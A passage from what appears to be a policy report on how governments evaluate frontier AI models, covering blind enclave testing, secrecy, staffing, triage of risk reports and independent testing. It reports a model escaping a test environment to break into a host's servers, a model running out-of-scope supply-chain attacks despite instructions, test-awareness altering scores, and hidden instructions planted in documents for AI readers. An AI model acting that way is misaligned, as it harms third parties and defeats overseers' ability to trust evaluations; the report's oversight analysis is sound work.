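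In 2026 Google DeepMind used the method with a model that it does keep private, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model on unreleased prompts about subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body, used its own secret prompts on harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

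The trial was still easier than testing a leading model would be. Flash Lite fits on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models would need many linked machines. Google's engineers judged it too much work to remove all their proprietary code, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. The enclave's guarantees also depend on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding. In this trial, Google owned the model, provided the cloud, and ran the service that verified the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google. That may be acceptable for questions about harmful content, but a government would probably want an independent cloud provider before uploading classified questions about weapons.

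Trask and colleagues found that computing power is no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review take more effort. The developer can also refuse. Beers and Toner note that OpenMined's process has so far let the model's owner reject any question, and they suggest legislation for cases where an owner declines important research. If Corvane had agreed, an enclave would have let officials test its model without revealing their questions, but it would not have helped with the appendix, which a person has to read.

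### Leaks and inaction

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because nobody can take back a copied set of model weights or an exact description of how to bypass a filter. The risk grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking a document, the chance of a leak would be 5% with ten readers and 39% with a hundred. These figures are illustrative, but they are a reason to keep the list of readers short and to choose them for what they can understand rather than for their rank.

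Critics worry that secrecy hides government inaction or favouritism towards some companies. In September 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued over the voluntary framework that the White House completed under Executive Order 14409. It says it is seeking only the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the legal basis, not classified information. An official had told reporters in August that the framework was unclassified, but that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" it. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 60 pages of records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

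Trade secrets do not explain why the framework is secret. Bot Mutiny reports that the government withheld the seven-page text under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, which cover classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged internal discussion. The government did not cite Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets. Its use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August, although the government may have classified part of the text or the official may have been wrong.

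TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports the White House's argument that parts of the testing need to stay secret. That is a good reason to protect the tests, but a weak one for hiding the participants' names or the programme's legal basis. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmarks with the EU's public criteria for classifying models by risk.

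Secrecy also hinders safety research. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts. Protect Democracy argues that the people now working on this kind of failure cannot find out whether the government's review tests for it, and that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen.

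None of this proves that officials are idle, because outsiders can't distinguish an office that acts on every report from one that reads none. To help them do so, a government could use the record of receipt to publish, after a six-month delay, how many disclosures it received, how many a specialist read before the model's release, and how many led to a request or a decision. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, these counts might reveal when a company was preparing a release, but the delay would remove most of that risk. An auditor with a clearance could check the published counts against the files.

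## Hiring and keeping people who can judge the material

Officials have to hire specialists before a disclosure arrives if they want one to read it before the model's release. In the invented example, Corvane gave officials six weeks. The Trump administration's 2025 hiring plan aims to fill a federal post in under 80 days, and a new employee may then wait months for a security clearance.

### The skills needed to read a risk report

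Corvane's 140 pages would need at least five kinds of reader:

- Someone who has trained large models can say whether the training might have taught this one to recognise tests, and whether a little more training would raise its score.
- An evaluation designer can judge what the 44% average is worth. She would ask who chose the 50% threshold, how many runs lie behind each figure, and whether the questions were harder in the runs where the model mentioned a test.
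- A cybersecurity expert can assess how easily someone could steal the weights or get past the filters.
- A biologist or chemist can tell whether the questions cover the steps that usually defeat people trying to make a weapon, or only facts from a textbook.
- A lawyer knows whether officials can demand the appendix, who may read it, and what evidence an order would need.

Governments have plenty of lawyers, and their intelligence agencies and laboratories employ experts in hacking and weapons. IFP, a Washington think tank, expects CAISI to develop its tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with departments that already have the expertise. Model training and evaluation design are probably the scarcest skills in government. Few organisations besides the developers can afford to train a frontier model, and evaluation design is a young field. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from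 more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that recruiting for government was difficult and recruiting testing and evaluation experts harder still, because they could easily earn more elsewhere.

People who combine two of these skills are rarer still. In autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute was advertising for a senior software engineer to work on chemistry and biology. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) summarises the list of specialists CAISI wanted, which ranged from software engineers and AI researchers to structural biologists and experts in measuring AI systems but included no lawyers.

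The work is also slow. IFP points out that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to learn whether the model failed a question or the question was faulty.

### Staff, budgets and computing power

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | About 250 (August 2025) | Less than a third of UK AISI's number (mid-2026) |
| Technical staff | About 90 (August 2025); more than 100 (later, undated) | No separate count |
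| Yearly budget | £66 million (September 2026) | $10 million (November 2026); about $15 million with a loan (fiscal year 2026) |
| Computing power | "Ample" (September 2026) | No figure for what it has; IFP's estimate of what it needs is about $6 million a year |

The August 2025 figures for UK AISI come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and the later figure comes from the AI Security Institute itself. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute had "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but that probably counts only the technical staff.

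CAISI probably has a few dozen people, though its size is harder to establish. Transformer's mid-2026 comparison gave UK AISI more than three times CAISI's staff. That would put CAISI below 84 people if Transformer counted all 250 British staff, and below 34 if it counted only 100. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 if CAISI bought nothing else.

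Published accounts of CAISI's budget seem to conflict because some count a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal technology. IFP explains that the loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, adding about $5 million to each and bringing the total to about $15 million a year. The loan predated CAISI's present name and was for a narrower purpose, mainly building evaluation tools and testing models.

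The two totals also explain why journalists disagree about how far CAISI is behind Britain. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, £66 million is about $88 million. That is almost six times $15 million, which matches Transformer's comparison, and almost nine times $10 million, which is close to the "one-eighth" in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. For late 2026, $10 million is the better figure because the loan period is over. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, but the Associated Press was still reporting $10 million in November.

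British funding is growing. Mint's *AI oversight* says UK AISI received £240 million in 2025. That is more than three and a half times its yearly budget, so the money probably covers several years. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, but does not say how many years the new money will cover.

These sources don't show how much computing power either institute has. The word "ample" comes from a job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*. The $6 million for CAISI is derived from IFP's plan for a fully funded centre costing $84 million a year, which sets aside 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing. Evaluators don't need large computers when a developer gives them remote access, because the model runs on the developer's machines. They need their own to test models that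 anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2, and to run classified tests that no developer is allowed to see.

### How UK AISI hired quickly

UK AISI pays its technical staff more than the civil service normally would. Most offers for its misuse team, which tries to break through models' safeguards, fall between £65,000 and £145,000. According to the advertisement, the role is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital jobs. At the top level, a "technical allowance" adds £70,395 to the base salary of £74,605, so nearly half of the pay is outside the ordinary scale. By comparison, The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 in June 2026 for a post in a unit that researches AI and hacking.

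The UK's AI Security Institute also recruits from abroad. According to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, it can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, although other staff must meet civil service nationality rules. Xander Davies, an American who co-leads the misuse team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can hire only EU citizens.

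Well-known recruits attracted others, because researchers deciding whether to leave a laboratory could see that respected colleagues had already done so. Geoffrey Irving had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became UK AISI's chief scientist, and Jade Leung had led OpenAI's governance team. Transformer also reported that the government deliberately freed the institute from much of the normal bureaucracy. The institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, compared it to "great startups within government".

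American officials have less room to do this. Mahmood (2026) reports in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, that the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. Awards and bonuses could bring the total up to $250,600. Median pay for software engineers at AI companies was more than $500,000, although that figure comes from a website where employees report their own pay. Agencies can exceed the limits for a few posts that the government's personnel office deems critical, and IFP says NIST can use special pay authorities for senior scientists.

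Federal hiring is slow partly because the normal rules require agencies to rank applicants formally and interview a set number of them. Direct-hire authority lets agencies skip most of this for technical AI jobs until 2028. Mahmood thinks finding suitable candidates is harder than choosing among them. CAISI has tried to widen its search with an office in San Francisco and an online form for anyone interested.

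UK AISI's top advertised salary of £145,000 is about $193,000 at The New York Times' exchange rate, slightly below the ordinary American limit, so Britain's pay advantage is smaller than it looks. Britain pays well by the standards of its own public sector but has not matched the laboratories, several of which also recruit in London.

### Permanent posts, secondments, fellowships and contractors

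A government can bring in expertise without offering a career. The costs and risks below apply mainly to the United States.

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | About $350,000 a year for a technical employee, with overheads | Slow, but faster with direct-hire authority | New staff are easy to dismiss, and experienced staff leave for industry |
| Secondment from a university or nonprofit | The two employers can share it | Fairly quick once they agree | The expert returns home with the knowledge |
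| Fellowship of one or two years | A salary, plus central recruitment | Quick once a cohort is ready | The fellow leaves soon after learning the job |
| Part-time appointment, up to 130 days a year | Pay for the days worked | Quick | The expert keeps a private job and its conflicts |
| Contractor | A fee for each project | Quick only under an existing contract | Officials may be unable to judge the work |

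Even permanent posts can be insecure, because newly hired civil servants are usually on probation. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* reported in early 2025 that this was true of virtually all of the institute's staff. The White House had suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees, and dismissing them could have emptied the institute. The administration later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals.

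The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets American agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, but not from private companies, where most frontier AI expertise is. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for company staff, and Mahmood wants Congress to extend it to other agencies. IFP calls such loans piecemeal and says they would not be enough even for a limited CAISI costing $26 million a year.

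In December 2025 the federal personnel office announced a fellowship program called the US Tech Force. The office plans cohorts of 1,000 technologists on terms of one to two years, and it received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the program's first month. Expressing interest is a weak commitment, and most of those people have probably never trained a frontier model, but the response is some evidence that low pay does not put everyone off. Kratsios also wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty".

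A fellow on a one-year term who needs six months to get a clearance has only six months left to read classified material. Temporary engineers may be more useful for building test suites. IFP expects many tests to run for years once built, so CAISI would need most of its engineers at the start and could later move them to other work, such as running the tests. Fellows could fill some of those early posts. Reading risk reports suits permanent staff better, because the reader needs to remember what the same developer claimed last year.

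Contractors can supply rare skills, and IFP's budget sets aside 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants. But, as with the European Commission's outside experts, someone in government still has to be able to recognise a poor answer. Some evaluation firms also work for the developers. The best arrangement is probably a permanent core of evaluation designers and people who have trained models, supported by secondees, fellows and contractors.

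### Conflicts of interest

Most people who know how to train a frontier model learned at a frontier developer. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Jade Leung became UK AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Recruits who have worked at a developer know what a company might leave out of a report. But they may also go easy on former colleagues, or be too hard on a company they left on bad terms.

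The conflict of interest from owning shares is easier to measure. Suppose a CAISI evaluator still owns $1 million of Corvane stock. If her findings delay Corvane's model and the stock falls 5%, she loses $50,000, about a quarter of the highest ordinary federal salary.

US law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, so she would have to sell the shares or stay out of the case. An official who sells can often postpone the tax on the gain, but she gives up any future growth, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Mahmood says the prospect of divesting deters experts from joining. If she stays out of the case instead, the agency has one fewer expert to work on it. If only four officials can judge a biology evaluation and two of them keep their Corvane shares, only two can review Corvane's report.

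Federal ethics rules also generally keep new officials from working on specific matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless the agency authorises the work. An agency short of specialists will be tempted to grant many exceptions. It could reduce the risk of bias by having someone without ties to the company review the official's conclusions, and by recording who contributed to each assessment.

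Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would be simpler but would remove many of the best candidates. In April 2026 the White House removed a new CAISI director after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Other laboratory employees considering government work may conclude that their experience will count against them. With a published rule on shares and recent employers, they would at least know in advance what they had to give up.

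Officials who hope to join a developer later have a different conflict, because they have a reason not to annoy it while they are in government. American officials must step aside from matters affecting a company once they begin discussing a job with it. After they leave, the law permanently bars them from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they handled, but they may still take the job. In Britain, departing civil servants may need approval for related work, and the government can impose a waiting period.

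Even with these rules, a former evaluator could remember the secret test questions and pass them to a developer without copying any files. Confidentiality agreements help, but his old institute would be wise to replace the most sensitive questions he has seen.

The body can also come to depend on developers. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide Britain's new biosecurity programme with up to £200 million in model credits and access. The programme is separate from UK AISI and is meant to detect biological threats, not judge developers. But a government that relies on a company's gifts for one safety programme may hesitate to criticise that company in another.

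### Whether more money would fix the shortage

CAISI needs more money. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give it a permanent legal basis, told the July hearing that CAISI would need close to $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million, and he withdrew an amendment that would have raised this to $100 million, saying nobody could yet know the exact need. Transformer reports that House rules also stopped lawmakers from going above $20 million. IFP argues that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That comparison is weak, because testing a model costs no more in a country with a larger budget.

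An extra $10 million would pay for about 28 more technical staff at IFP's cost per person, but CAISI still could not pay any of them above the legal limits unless Congress or the personnel office changed the rules or granted exceptions. More money would therefore fix only part of CAISI's shortage. It would provide more specialists and computers, but would probably do less to attract the few people whom the laboratories most want to keep.

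Britain's experience also counts against the claim. UK AISI has far more money than CAISI, yet its careers page lists Irving and Yarin Gal, a former research director, as having left their posts. In autumn 2026 it was recruiting a research director. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says he will stay on as an adviser and encourages people to apply, so there is no sign that he left over pay.

GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes two obstacles that a larger budget would not remove. Rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and slow clearances can keep experts who are new to Britain out of classified discussions. UK AISI's careers page says the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires at least ten. An American biologist whom UK AISI hires this month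 may therefore be unable to read a classified appendix until 2028. Governments could ease the clearance problem by accepting an ally's vetting or by classifying less of each document.

Researchers also want their work to matter. Explaining his move to government in *Why I joined AISI*, Irving described coordination as important and under-resourced, and he later praised the institute's access to senior decision-makers. CAISI has had trouble offering that kind of influence. It has lost two directors since April, and in October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A specialist might accept a third of a laboratory salary to shape government decisions, but would have less reason to do so if nobody used their reports.

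In its job advertisements, UK AISI also promises access to models before their release, which few employers outside the laboratories can offer. When Anthropic withheld its latest model in September, the institute lost a chance to test it and probably became somewhat less attractive to researchers who would have to take a pay cut to join.

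## Sorting reports when there are more than staff can read

An office that hires good specialists still has to get the right report to them in time. In the invented example, the specialist didn't get to Corvane's report until the model was on sale, because thirty earlier documents were ahead of it. Each document a developer sends leaves less time to read the others, so sending more can leave a government less informed. Regulators of pollution, banks and cars faced this problem long before AI offices did.

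### Filter failure

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes how US agencies become overloaded with information when they write regulations, especially the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. The law requires an agency to "consider" everything that companies and campaigners send it, and courts expect it to respond to the senders' criticisms. Senders can write as much as they like, and the agency has to do all the reading. Wagner calls this lack of any limit or incentive to be brief "filter failure", a term she takes from the writer Clay Shirky. She contrasts it with appeal courts, which restrict the pages, margins and even font size of lawyers' briefs.

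Filter failure can lead to what she calls information capture, in which one party gains control of a decision through the volume and technicality of its submissions. This can happen even when officials are honest and no one intends it, whereas older theories of capture assume that companies win officials over with favours or the promise of a job. As the submissions mount, public-interest groups with small budgets can't keep up and drop out. The agency then loses the opponents who would have pointed out weak arguments, and has to deal alone with a well-funded industry that may sue.

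A confidential disclosure has no such opponents from the start, because only the government and the company see it. But an AI office has an easier task than Wagner's agencies in one respect, because it doesn't have to answer every paragraph of a risk report. It can skip whatever is irrelevant, provided it has the absorptive capacity to recognise it.

### The crying-wolf model

A company may also send too much because it is afraid of leaving something out. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled this for banks, which must tell the US government about transactions that look like money laundering. The model has four steps:

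1. A bank handles a transaction that might be laundering. If it pays to monitor the transaction, it gets a high or low signal of suspicion, which is right more often than not.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report. A short form cannot convey everything the bank knows, so in the model the government learns only whether a report exists.
3. The government investigates, putting in effort in proportion to the probability of laundering.
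4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for a needless report.

A transaction with a low signal could still be laundering, so the bank will report it if the expected fine for not reporting exceeds the cost of filing, c. The expected fine is β × I × F, where β is the probability that a low-signal transaction is laundering, I is the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering, and F is the fine.

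As an invented example, suppose that 10% of transactions are laundering and that the signal a bank gets from monitoring is right 90% of the time. Half of the transactions with a high signal are then laundering, but only 1.2% of those with a low signal. If the bank reports only transactions with a high signal, the government learns a great deal from each report. Suppose also that monitoring a transaction and filing a report each cost $100, and that the government uncovers 2% of unreported laundering. A fine below about $66,000 is then too small to make monitoring worthwhile. If the fine is above about $410,000, it is cheaper for the bank to report everything.

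Once the bank does that, a transaction with a report is no more likely to be laundering than any other, so the probability is back at 10%. The government has to spread its effort evenly, and the share of laundering it catches falls from 74% to 16%, the same as if the bank reported nothing. Society is worse off than with no reports, because the bank has paid for monitoring and filing that help nobody.

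Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and possibly a fee for each report. He also warns that lowering the cost of filing can make the problem worse, because that cost discourages needless reports. The warning applies to AI developers, whose models can draft a long report at very little cost.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts found that American banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, as fines rose. Prosecutions for laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model, but prosecutors may also have turned to other crimes. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea by comparing detailed Italian data on reports before and after inspections. Inspections led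 banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. So moderate pressure can produce useful reports, as the model also predicts for mid-range fines.

The model fits AI less well because there are few AI developers. A bank's report can get lost among hundreds of thousands of similar ones, but an office that receives reports from a handful of developers can at least open them all. A frontier developer's report also contains far more than a statement that something is suspicious. The dilution would happen inside the report, where a warning on page 96 could be obscured by the other 139 pages.

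Fear of fines also cannot explain excessive reporting to UK AISI or CAISI, which cannot impose them. The European Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete answer but not for a needlessly long one. The incentives this creates for providers therefore resemble those in the model, and a cautious lawyer will probably tell a provider to send everything.

### How NHTSA missed the ignition switch

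In some General Motors (GM) cars, a knock from the driver's knee could turn off the ignition while the car was moving, which shut down the engine and disabled the air bags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, had received reports of the fault since 2003 but did not identify it before GM's recall in 2014.

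The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General spent almost a year examining how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handled reports of vehicle defects. Auditors interviewed NHTSA's screeners, watched one of them work, checked their records, and attended the meetings that decided what to investigate. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015) reports that a single employee did the first screening of every consumer complaint. Nearly 78,000 arrived in 2014, or about 330 each working day. He spent roughly half his day on other duties, which would leave about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. He forwarded about 10% to eight advanced screeners, and the auditors found no assurance that anyone looked at the rest again.

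He forwarded even fewer of the complaints about the GM cars, passing on 27 of the 926 that NHTSA received between a change in record-keeping in 2013 and the recall in February 2014. The advanced screeners noted that front air bags had failed to deploy in 11 of these 27 cases, but did not pursue them because they saw no trend or only a minimal hazard.

NHTSA staff had too many reports to read, but they also lacked knowledge they needed to assess them, and reducing the volume would not have fixed that. In 2007 two employees reviewed the file on a fatal crash, and neither noted a state trooper's report in it that named the ignition switch as a possible reason the air bags had failed. Staff did not thoroughly understand when the air bags were supposed to deploy, and three screeners assigned to air bags had no training in them.

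NHTSA agreed to all 17 of the auditors' recommendations, which included better training. But it had already written a training plan in response to an audit in 2011, and the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the agency had still not carried it out.

Car manufacturers' reports to NHTSA are a better comparison for AI than the consumer complaints. The complaints came from tens of thousands of drivers who each knew one car, and NHTSA had to find a pattern by counting them. An AI office hears from a few companies that have already studied their own models in detail. The car manufacturers also had to send reports and had an interest in what the agency concluded. Staff told the auditors that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid categorising an incident as a fire. NHTSA had the authority to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it, and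 the director of its defects office said the office relied on the "honor system".

### Banks' reports as an archive

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies about their use of the reports banks file (*Anti-Money Laundering*, 2020). More than 72% of these agencies' personnel had used the reports between 2015 and 2018, with a margin of error of three percentage points. Law enforcement agencies searched the database of reports for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31% more than in 2014. These figures combine suspicious-activity reports with other filings, such as automatic reports of cash transactions above $10,000.

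The survey suggests that the reports are useful, but it counted the people who use them and did not measure how many of the reports get used. BuzzFeed News cited unnamed sources who said that most suspicious-activity reports are never read. Both could be true, because thousands of investigators may draw on a small part of a very large database. According to the ABA Banking Journal, GAO later found that law enforcement agencies largely don't collect data on their use of the reports. As a result, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that runs the database, cannot give banks full feedback on which reports were useful, so banks cannot learn what to leave out.

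Access was also uneven. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* cites GAO figures showing that more than 85% of federal law enforcement offices could search the database directly, compared with 54% of state offices and 1% of local ones. Some reports may have gone unused because the police who needed them could not easily search for them.

An investigator who has a suspect's name can search the banks' filings for it, so a report that nobody read on arrival may still help years later. After an incident, an AI office could search its own archive in the same way to check what the developer had told it beforehand. An archive is much less useful for preventing harm, because an official has to know about the problem on page 96 to search for it, and finding it after Corvane's release helps less. There are few AI developers, so an AI office can also aim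 to have someone read every report once, which would be hopeless with the banks' filings.

### The hours a small team has

Suppose a government receives regular reports on the most capable models, like the Model Reports that developers send to the AI Office. All the figures here are invented:

8 providers × 2 models each × 5 reports per model a year × 30 expert hours per report = 2,400 hours

After testing, meetings and leave, three specialists each have 1,000 hours a year for reading, or 3,000 hours in total. The reports take up 80% of that. If the providers release three more models, the work grows to 19 × 5 × 30 = 2,850 hours, or 95%. The average report would then take four times as long to get through the office, but a budget official might see no reason to hire anyone because the team would still have more hours than it needs.

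We can see why from a simple queue. Suppose the specialists review each report together, spending ten hours each. With their reading hours spread over 220 working days, a report takes 2.2 working days if nothing else is waiting. Let S be this review time and u the utilisation, the share of the team's reading time in use.

A new report finds N others in the office on average. The team deals with those first, so the new report's total time in the office is T = (N + 1) × S. In a steady queue, N also equals the rate at which reports arrive, u/S, multiplied by the time each one stays, T. Substituting this for N gives T = uT + S, and therefore:

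T = S / (1 − u)

| Utilisation | Reports a year | Time in the office, as a multiple of the bare review time | Average working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 80 | 5 | 11 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 22 |
| 95% | 95 | 20 | 44 |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 220 |

Corvane sent its report six weeks, or 30 working days, before release. At 80% utilisation, the team would on average finish the review in 11 working days, leaving almost four weeks to question the company. At 95%, it would on average finish nearly three weeks after the release.

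Reports wait because they arrive irregularly and take different amounts of time to review. If reports of equal length arrived at equal intervals, none would have to wait until the work exceeded the team's hours. The formula assumes that reports arrive at random, that their review times vary widely, and that the team reads them in order. If every report took the same time to review, the multiple at 95% would be 10.5 instead of 20. But rival developers may launch models in the same month, and quarterly filings tend to fall due together, which would make the waits longer than those in the table.

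### Ways to sort the reports

A team can change the order in which it reads reports without adding hours. Suppose a fifth of the reports are urgent and go to the front of the queue. At 95% utilisation, the urgent ones would take about five working days on average and the others about 54. This works only if the severity levels are right. Corvane rated its own model's danger as low. NHTSA's first screener gave lower priority to engine problems, although a stalling engine was a sign of the ignition fault.

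It would be safer for the office to set the level itself, using facts an administrator can check, such as how soon the developer plans to release the model, how close a score is to the threshold for concern, and whether the company has withheld anything. An administrator who knew nothing about model testing could still rate Corvane's report as urgent on all three grounds.

Staff would save time if some reports listed only what had changed. Suppose four of the five yearly reports on each model did this, and each took 20 hours to review instead of 30. The work for all 19 models would fall from 2,850 hours a year to 2,090, which would bring utilisation down to about 70%. According to the formula, a report's average time in the office would fall from 44 working days to about five. But staff could miss a gradual change, such as a score that rises from 44% to 49% in five small steps, because no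 single update may look important. The office should therefore still require a full report once a year and keep earlier reports for as long as the law allows.

A standard form lets the office compare companies and find the important figures quickly. A form with questions about how often the model mentioned being tested, and how it scored in those runs, would have made Corvane put the 40%, 22% and 58% at the front. But a form needs precise definitions. NHTSA gave manufacturers 24 broad categories, and no detailed guidance, for vehicles that may have more than 15,000 components. GM filed one description of the ignition fault under engines, another under electrical systems, and a service bulletin about it under steering. Even a precise form covers only problems that officials already know about, so it should end with an open question about anything else that worried the company's staff.

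Sampling means choosing some low-priority reports at random and reading them in full. It works well when there are many reports. NHTSA could have re-read 1% of the complaints that its first screener set aside, about 700 a year, and learned roughly how many serious ones he was missing. An AI office has too few reports for this. If it samples 8 of 76 low-priority reports and 4 of the 76 involve a serious problem, it has a 37% chance of finding at least one of the 4. Sampling may still deter a developer from hiding problems, because the developer cannot know which reports the office will read closely.

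The office could also have an AI model read every report on the day it arrives. The model could compare Corvane's report with the previous one, list every figure near a threshold, and point a specialist to page 96 within minutes. It could also miss that page without anyone noticing. NHTSA used a much simpler program, a statistical filter, to pick out manufacturers' field reports for review. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in the .docx format, which the filter could not read. The auditors found 13 reports from that period that may have concerned the ignition fault. NHTSA staff had reviewed only one of them before the recall, and they didn't notice the problem with the filter until afterwards.

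Language models add some risks. A developer could test its draft report on the same model, which may be its own product, and reword the text until the summary sounds reassuring. A document could contain hidden instructions to the model that reads it. The office would also have to run the model on a secure system to avoid sending one company's secrets to another. Officials could reduce these risks by testing the tool on old reports with known problems and checking each day that it had processed every file. They should let the tool move reports up the queue but not remove them.

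### Asking for less

The simplest way to shorten a queue is to ask for fewer or shorter documents. Wagner recommends limits on what companies may submit, partly because they can usually condense their own material more cheaply than an agency can. She quotes a trade association whose dispute with the Environmental Protection Agency had filled about a foot and a half of shelf space. The association cut its case to 100 pages to meet an appeals court's page limit, and admitted that on some of the issues it dropped, "we were just whining". A developer may also learn something from having to choose its ten most important findings.

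The people who use the reports often oppose collecting fewer of them. GAO describes a proposal to double the dollar thresholds above which banks must report, which would have cut suspicious-activity reports by 21% and cash-transaction reports by 65% in 2018. Some industry associations supported it, but law enforcement agencies were generally concerned that they would lose intelligence and that their investigations would suffer. The agencies don't pay the banks' reporting costs, so they had little reason to accept fewer reports.

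A more serious objection is that summaries hide what matters. When GM reported the fatal crash that the two NHTSA employees later reviewed, it categorised the crash as involving none of the systems or components on the agency's list. The trooper's report about the ignition switch was in the supporting documents, so an agency that had asked only for the category would not have received that evidence. In Wagner's field, an opponent can sometimes point out what a company has left out, but only the officials who read a confidential report can do that.

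Governments should therefore limit the number of routine reports and the length of summaries, but not the evidence behind them. The office would specify which figures the summary must include, and the developer would submit the full document and test records with it. Corvane would then have to put the two scores, 22% and 58%, on a two-page form, and a specialist who saw them could turn to page 96 the same day.

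## Checking developers' claims by independent testing

Even a specialist who reads page 96 of Corvane's report on the day it arrives can only suspect a problem. Corvane chose the questions, the runs and the threshold, so officials have to test the model themselves to confirm the problem or rule it out.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much a developer's test results can differ from a government's. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, describes Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

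UK AISI tested Astra before its release in a different simulation, which set limits on what the model could attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, planting malicious code in out-of-scope software that others rely on. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The article does not give the number of runs, but the percentages would fit 14 and 3 out of 48.

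Both sets of results may be right. Ordinary programming tasks seldom give a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas UK AISI based its test on what it knew of earlier incidents and switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks. Astra may also have detected that the environment was simulated. But an official with only the system card would have concluded that this kind of problem was shrinking. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

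### A test in seven steps

Suppose officials test Corvane's model in the six weeks (30 working days) before its release. The staffing and times in this table are illustrative, for an institute that already has an agreement with Corvane and a stock of tasks to adapt.

| Step | Staff | Working days | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope | Evaluation designer, lawyer | 3 | None |
| Obtain a suitable version | Two engineers | 3 | The developer's, if access is remote |
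| Prepare tasks | Three specialists | 5 | A few trial runs |
| Run them | Two engineers | 3 | A few dollars for a set of questions, hundreds for a long hacking run |
| Compare results with claims | Four specialists | 8 | A second model to search the transcripts |
| Report back | Evaluation designer, director | 2 | None |
| Retest the fix | Three specialists | 5 | About as much as the first runs |

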